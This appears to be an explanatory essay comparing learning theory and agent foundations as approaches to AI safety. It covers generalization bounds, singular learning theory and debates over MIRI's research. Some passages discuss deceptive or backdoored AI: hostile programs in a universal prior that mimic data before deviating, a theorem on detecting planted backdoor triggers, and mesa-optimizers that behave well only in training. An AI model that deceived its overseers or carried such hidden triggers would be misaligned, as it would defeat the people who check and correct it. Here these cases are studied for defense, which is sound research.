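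A bound based on VC dimension holds for every distribution, including the one with random labels, where accuracy on training images and on new images differed by 90 percentage points. For the same model class and sample size, the bound must therefore allow an equally large gap with the true labels, so it can't explain why that gap was only 14 points. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labeling of n points described by d numbers each, so 103,072 parameters are enough for 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers.

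*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a learner whose training only ever reached a small, simple part of the class would have failed to fit the random labels. Such a restriction therefore doesn't explain the result, and neither do techniques that discourage complicated solutions, which raised accuracy on new images only from 86% to 89%.

### Bounds for the rule that training finds

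Another kind of bound depends on the rule that the learner ends up with as well as on the class. Before seeing the data, one gives each rule h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

true error of h ≤ training error of h + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

where n is the number of examples. The weights express a preference for some rules without excluding the others. For instance, a rule that a program of b bits can compute might have weight 2^(−b).

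With 50,000 images and δ = 0.01, a network compressible to 1,000 bits would have a true error at most 8.4 percentage points above its training error. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels has to store about 166,000 bits, because each label is one of ten. The bound on its error is above 100%, which is consistent with its failure on new images.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that decades-old bounds of this kind explain the random-label experiment. It cites one that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on the same collection of photographs, with 95% confidence. That bound is informative, but such bounds can be calculated only after training, because they depend on how well the network fits the data and how far it can be compressed. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks seem to end up more compressible.

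The bounds are much looser for language models. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that many standard bounds give no useful information about these models. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) offers a new bound and tests it on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model's average loss is 7.37 bits per word or word fragment on the sample, and the bound for new text is 14.84 bits. Guessing uniformly from the vocabulary would give a loss of 15.62 bits.

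Even a tight bound of this kind wouldn't rule out a rare exception. An exception that added 200 bits to the 1,000-bit network would raise the margin in the bound only from 8.4 to 9.1 points.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, studies how many parameter settings do almost as well as the best one. As the tolerated loss ε above the minimum shrinks, the volume of settings within it shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. An ordinary isolated minimum with d parameters has λ = d/2, but in a neural network many settings compute the same function, so λ can be much smaller. For a Bayesian learner with n examples and a true distribution in its class, the expected extra log loss is about λ/n. If a network with a million parameters had λ = 1,000, its expected extra loss would be 500 times smaller than if λ were d/2.

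Among solutions with equal loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lowest λ, as *Patterning* (2026) explains. This favors simple algorithms, which may still pursue the wrong objective. Networks learn by gradient descent, however, and *You Are What You Eat* (2025) cautions that this need not lead to the parameters a Bayesian learner would find most probable. Researchers have estimated local versions of λ in language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). But the link between these local values and generalization is so far only empirical, according to *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026).

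### Hostile hypotheses in a universal prior

Solomonoff induction considers all programs, including ones that contain optimizers. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that some of these optimizers could gain control of its predictions. A short program can describe the laws of a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. If those beings worked out that a learner was using the Solomonoff prior, they could arrange for the program's output to match the learner's observations for a long time. They could then make the program output a false prediction when doing so would influence the learner in their favor.

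A program that simulates a world with intelligent beings in it might be shorter than the intended hypothesis, which has to describe both the laws of physics and the bridge rules that pick out the learner's data. The simulated beings could work out for themselves which data to imitate.

The main reply is that a hypothesis loses weight when it makes false predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that Solomonoff induction's predictions eventually merge with those of any computable source. Suppose a 1,000-bit program predicts every observation correctly and with certainty. By the mixture bound, the learner's total log loss is then at most 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693. Each time the learner gives the true observation a probability below one half, its loss grows by more than ln 2, so this happens fewer than 1,000 times.

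As in online learning, the bound limits the number of errors but not their timing. Suppose a hostile program has 980 bits, 20 fewer than the true program. As long as both predict correctly, the hostile program has 2^20, or about a million, times as much weight. If they were the only two hypotheses, the learner would assign the actual outcome a probability of about one in a million when the hostile program deviated. The hostile program would then lose all its weight, but the error would add only about 14 to the total loss, far less than the 693 the bound allows.

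The argument doesn't establish that hostile programs are shorter. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the prior depends on the choice of universal computer, so the honest program might be shorter on another computer. A realistic learner also couldn't run a program that simulates a universe. A limit on running time would exclude such programs, but not every smaller optimizer.

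### When a defender can detect a planted trigger

Learning theory has sharper results for the case where someone deliberately plants the exception and the trigger is random. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which an attacker chooses a distribution and a function f from a known class. An input, the trigger, is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker replaces f with another function from the class that gives a different output on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. A defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must determine which.

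A defender with unlimited computing power can provably be right with probability 1 − C × (VC dimension) × ε, where C is a constant, and can always be right at least half the time by guessing. No defender can do better, except for a difference in the constant. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the chance of error is about 0.1%, ignoring the constant. With the same ε and a VC dimension of a million, the defender may do no better than guess.

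To reach this accuracy, the defender labels small random samples with the function it received, learns from each sample to predict the output on the suspicious input, and takes a majority vote of the predictions. The samples rarely include an altered input, so the vote usually gives the original output. This fails if the class shatters very large sets, for the same reason that learning from examples fails.

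The theorem doesn't apply directly to mesa-optimizers. Christiano and colleagues point out that a system that learns to behave well only in training need not misbehave on a randomly chosen input. Which inputs it misbehaves on depends on its architecture and training data.

### What researchers now ask of the theory

AISI asks whether learning theory can specify when mesa-optimizers arise and which training choices favor helpful or deceptive behavior. It also wants a computable prior that gives more weight to simple hypotheses and lets an agent find the best plan in time polynomial in the length of the hypotheses' descriptions. Guarantees could then apply to real systems instead of idealized ones such as Solomonoff induction.

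Some proposed training methods would ensure honest answers in all but a fraction ε of cases. AISI asks how to keep that fraction from growing after deployment and how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases. Such a restriction could make rare errors harmless without anyone having to find them all in advance.

AISI also asks for an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time even if the environment contains traps and lies outside the hypothesis class. The two-world example shows that this is impossible without further assumptions, so a solution would need something, such as a mentor or a known safe action, that remains reliable when the agent's model of the world is wrong.

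## How the two fields choose problems and judge progress

To address AISI's last request, a learning theorist would probably keep regret as the measure of success, assume a mentor or a known safe action, and work out how low regret can then be. An agent foundations researcher might first ask whether regret is the right measure for an agent that others can predict or copy.

### Starting with a standard or looking for one

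Learning theorists usually fix a hypothesis class and a source of data, define success, and then try to prove both that some algorithm succeeds with a certain number of examples and that no algorithm can succeed with far fewer. When the two bounds agree up to a constant factor, they settle how many examples are needed. Hanneke's 2016 result did this for PAC learning when the class contains a perfect hypothesis.

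A lower bound can also show that the guarantee a researcher hoped for is impossible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions Russo and Van Roy's result that regret in bandit problems grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, a measure of how much the learner has to find out. This made a similar bound seem plausible for environments with a short description and a small diameter, but the password game ruled it out, so Kosoy proposed a different quantity for the bound to depend on.

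Researchers in agent foundations often start without an agreed definition of success. MIRI has described its ideal researcher as someone who can think about thorny philosophical problems and formalize parts of them. Paradoxes help by eliminating candidate definitions. The five-and-ten problem, for example, shows that an agent can't judge its options simply by what it can prove would follow from them. Idealized models such as reflective oracles show that a consistent answer exists, even if no real agent could compute it.

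Work on logical uncertainty shows how a vague question can lead to a theorem. Researchers began by asking how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved statements. They tried several definitions, including one called inductive coherence, before settling on a criterion that treats the probabilities as prices and requires that no efficient trader can exploit them. They could then work much as learning theorists do, by constructing an algorithm and proving what it achieves.

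A learning theorist risks solving a precise problem that isn't the one that matters. For example, a learner can have low regret and still defect against tit-for-tat, earning half of what it could. An agent foundations researcher risks spending years on a paradox without knowing whether they are getting closer to an answer.

### Kosoy's case for combining them

Kosoy takes her questions from agent foundations and many of her tools from learning theory. In an interview with Will Petillo, she says her program rests on the hypothesis that learning captures most of what people mean by thinking. Learning here means using data to build a model of an unknown environment. She considers recent progress in machine learning strong support for this hypothesis.

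She starts from AIXI because it combines learning from evidence, a preference for simple hypotheses and planning, and she treats each of its defects as a research problem. AIXI is uncomputable, gives its own inputs a special role and values only what it observes. Suppose an agent wants fewer people to have malaria but sees only reports from clinics. It could score each set of reports by the expected number of cases given those reports. If the reports fit a world with 100 cases and a world with 300 equally well, the score is 200. But *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that a guarantee about such averages need not give a similar guarantee about the actual number of cases.

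AIXI is also optimal only on average over its prior, so it lacks a frequentist guarantee, which would hold for every environment in a class. Kosoy argues that such guarantees are part of what learning means. On her account, an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact, so a guarantee for every hypothesis in a class shows which facts the agent can learn and how quickly. Anyone who wants an AI to learn human values needs to know whether it can do so from the available data in a reasonable time.

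She adds that people observe only one universe, which isn't among the agent's hypotheses, so good average performance across imagined universes doesn't explain why an agent would succeed in this one. She also notes that humans evolved for tasks such as gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some underlying frequentist guarantee. The hint is weak, because success at a few new tasks doesn't show which class of environments the guarantee would cover.

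Kosoy starts from plausible assumptions, which she doesn't expect to prove correct, and tries to build a theory from them. If the theory turns out to be rich, to connect with other fields, to explain things or to be useful in practice, she counts that as evidence for the assumptions.

Kosoy applies this to expected utility. Well-known theorems show that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few natural conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Critics often attack one of the conditions. She replies that the theorems are only one piece of evidence for expected utility, and that the control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory built on it matter more. She thinks a productive critic would offer a better alternative, or a very concrete problem that expected utility can't solve.

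By this standard, infra-Bayesianism is a good example of how the two fields can work together. Kosoy told Petillo that she arrived at it by thinking about logical uncertainty, a topic people took up because of updateless decision theory and puzzles like Newcomb's problem. The resulting theory has regret bounds, which others can now check and improve.

A theory's success is limited evidence for its assumptions. VC theory is rich, useful and closely connected with other mathematics, but it doesn't explain why neural networks that can fit random labels predict well when trained on real ones. So a theory can pass most of Kosoy's tests and still leave out something important about the systems people build.

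Kosoy also argues that experiments alone aren't enough. A measured trend may break when systems cross some threshold or when developers switch to different algorithms, and without a theory nobody can predict where. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so researchers can study them without waiting for data. But she accepts that the theory must assume some facts about the world. Neural networks succeed on many real problems even though, in the worst case, no efficient algorithm could learn what they learn, so the world must have some property that makes it learnable. No one has yet described this property mathematically, but it may be that the world consists of parts one can model separately.

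### Judging a cat

John Wentworth and Abram Demski disagree about whether a theory of embedded agents should begin with learning. Their exchange began with Wentworth's post *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, which argues that most problems of embedded agency reduce to problems of abstraction. An abstraction discards information but still answers some questions reliably. A street map, for example, leaves out potholes and building fronts but shows how to get from one place to another. Wentworth wants to understand abstractions first and leave agents that change how they make models for later. He calls the problems raised by such agents "hard mode".

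Demski agreed that they are hard but considered them central. He argued that one can't expect a bounded agent to get any single decision right, because it hasn't worked out everything that follows from what it knows. It may not even have learned how to respond sensibly to its own uncertainty. One can only ask whether it improves over time, provided nothing kills it first. A logical inductor meets this standard because its prices obey the laws of probability in the limit, though they may break them on any given day.

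Wentworth replied that the simplest agent takes in some data, does a finite amount of computation and acts once. He expects little progress on agents that improve over time until researchers understand these "one-shot" agents. He uses cats as an example, since people recognized that cats have goals, and worked out some of what cats want, long before anyone knew about evolution. A cat can learn a little, but it doesn't live forever or converge to optimal behavior, and he wants a theory that still applies to it.

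Demski answered that cats don't get everything right on the first try either. He also suspected that easier discoveries remain on the learning side, because researchers have studied single decisions much more. But he conceded that a theory of what happens in the limit neglects finite problems. He has sometimes called learning over time the easy version of the problem and one-shot rationality the hard one.

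Suppose a cat is deciding whether to jump between two roofs. Wentworth's approach seems right for predicting what it will do. An observer who knows that the cat wants the bird on the other roof, and that it can see the gap, can make a reasonable guess without knowing how it learned to jump. Judging whether the cat chose well is harder, because it had limited time and a limited brain, and neither Wentworth nor Demski has a standard for how much it should have worked out before deciding.

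Demski's approach sets a standard by looking at many jumps, but a guarantee that holds only in the limit doesn't help an animal that lives for 15 years. Finite-sample bounds are more useful to it. If the cat has 1,000 possible rules for judging gaps, one of them perfect, and picks one that fits all 231 of its practice jumps, it can be 99% confident that its rule is wrong on at most 5% of similar gaps. Demski's concession therefore applies to asymptotic results such as those for logical induction, and much less to PAC learning. But the PAC bound limits only the average error over gaps like those the cat practiced on. If the roofs are higher or farther apart than anything it has tried, the bound doesn't cover that jump, even though the jump could kill the cat.

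### Ideal agents and existing ones

Wentworth traces many of his disagreements with Demski to different goals. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, he explains that someone who wants to build an agent needs only one design with strong properties, while someone who wants to understand existing agents needs results that apply to all of them, even if those results are weaker. He considers logical induction a major step toward building agents but little help in understanding existing ones, since bacteria and cats probably don't contain logical inductors.

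mattmacdermott (2023), in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, calls these the normative and descriptive branches of agent foundations. He puts decision theory, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism in the normative branch, which he sums up as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI". Its most ambitious hope was to understand ideal agency well enough to build a safe AI by hand, but he thinks rapid progress with existing methods has made that look too slow. At its most ambitious, the descriptive branch aims to take the weights of a neural network, or a model of every cell in a squirrel, and find out what goals and beliefs the system has, if any.

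A reader who posts as DragonGod responded that normative research is largely misguided. DragonGod considers it an empirical question which assumptions make our universe learnable and how well algorithms generalize on common problems. Because the answers limit what intelligent systems can look like, DragonGod argues that a theory should describe the systems that learning actually produces, some of which may not be agents.

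Descriptive theories have their own difficulty, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also lists as a key problem. Any behavior is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that behavior. A cat that falls off a roof while chasing a bird could have wanted to fall. Behavior therefore reveals a system's goals only if the theory provides a further reason to prefer one explanation to another. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats agency as a way of modeling a system instead of a property that all agents share. On this view, people attribute memory or an understanding of other minds to a system when this gives a compact description that predicts well. This would favor the hypothesis that the cat wanted the bird, if that also predicts what it does on other days.

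Describing agents may also be a different kind of task from designing them, not just a harder one. In a reply to readers, mattmacdermott compares designing agents to writing a perfect chess program, and describing them to summarizing how an arbitrary program plays, which one could attempt without knowing the rules of chess.

### Outside assessments

The normative branch has drawn the most criticism from outside. MIRI called much of this work "highly reliable agent design", meaning the search for complete and principled accounts of how an agent should reason and decide. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

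In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty. Seven computer science professors, one graduate student, and Open Philanthropy's technical advisors reviewed the written work. Most reviewers found it technically nontrivial but unimpressive, although one paper, on a proof system that reasons about itself, was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead.

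MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research. But in that case outsiders also had no practical way to recognize progress, which is a serious problem for a field without agreed measures of success.

Logical induction, the one result in the review that wasn't yet written up, later changed the assessment. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed it very positively. This was a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, although Open Philanthropy remained skeptical of MIRI's research overall. The result may have persuaded an outsider because it had an explicit criterion and a proof that an algorithm meets it.

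The advisors also judged the research especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that scenario looks much more likely, so the criticism is stronger.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave his personal view in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). He agreed with MIRI that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory are unsatisfactory, but he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system helped anyone fix or design one. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people approve of, and gave MIRI's approach about a 10% chance of proving very helpful. He still favored funding some of the work, partly because few others would.

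Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that basic theory often helps people choose the right tools, and cited the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He argued that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with logical uncertainty, so its designers should understand how it does so. He suggested that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that the field was already using.

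Paul Christiano pointed out in the same discussion that Solomonoff induction and logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. He saw this as a reason to work on the shared problems before turning to topics like decision theory and self-reference. Another participant argued instead that if Solomonoff induction is unreliable, researchers should look for a better ideal rather than repair a faulty one, much as updateless decision theory replaced causal decision theory.

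### Is intelligence like momentum?

The question behind this dispute is whether a simple theory of intelligence exists. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that reasoning is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact formula. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no one can calculate it from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo suspected that intelligence was closer to fitness, since it looks messy in humans, animals and neural networks.

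One reader replied that even a firm rejection of realism wouldn't much change their view of MIRI's research. Another compared realists to early astronomers, who were wrong to be sure that planets move in circles but right to look for a simple rule. Ngo has since said that he changed his mind dramatically and now holds a view very close to the one he had criticized.

Learning theory offers some evidence both for and against a simple theory of intelligence. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a hypothesis class with a single number, even though flexibility sounds as vague as fitness. But that number doesn't predict how well a large neural network will perform. Some parts of intelligence may therefore have a simple theory even if the performance of a particular system doesn't.

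### Researchers in both fields

MIRI has moved toward public outreach and policy. Kosoy told Petillo that MIRI's staff believe there is too little time left to develop the theory. She disagrees, and argues that any delay gained through policy is valuable mainly because it gives researchers time to do this work.

In 2025 and 2026, Appel, Hutter, Kosoy, Pathak and Wyeth all published papers that connect the two fields, and AISI's research agenda includes questions from agent foundations for learning theorists. Kosoy has released recorded lectures on statistical learning theory, with homework, for people who want to join her program. Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint organized the course. Kosoy also supervises research through the PIBBSS fellowship.

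Soares has argued that adding researchers to an alignment program doesn't help much. Kosoy replies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that her program has many well-defined problems that people can work on in parallel. She also mentions a prize for such work from the organization ALTER. A newcomer can try to prove a proposed regret bound without first settling what rationality is. She told Petillo that the main bottleneck is the number of theorists. Her research still has little contact with experiments, and she hopes eventually to set up an experimental group alongside her.
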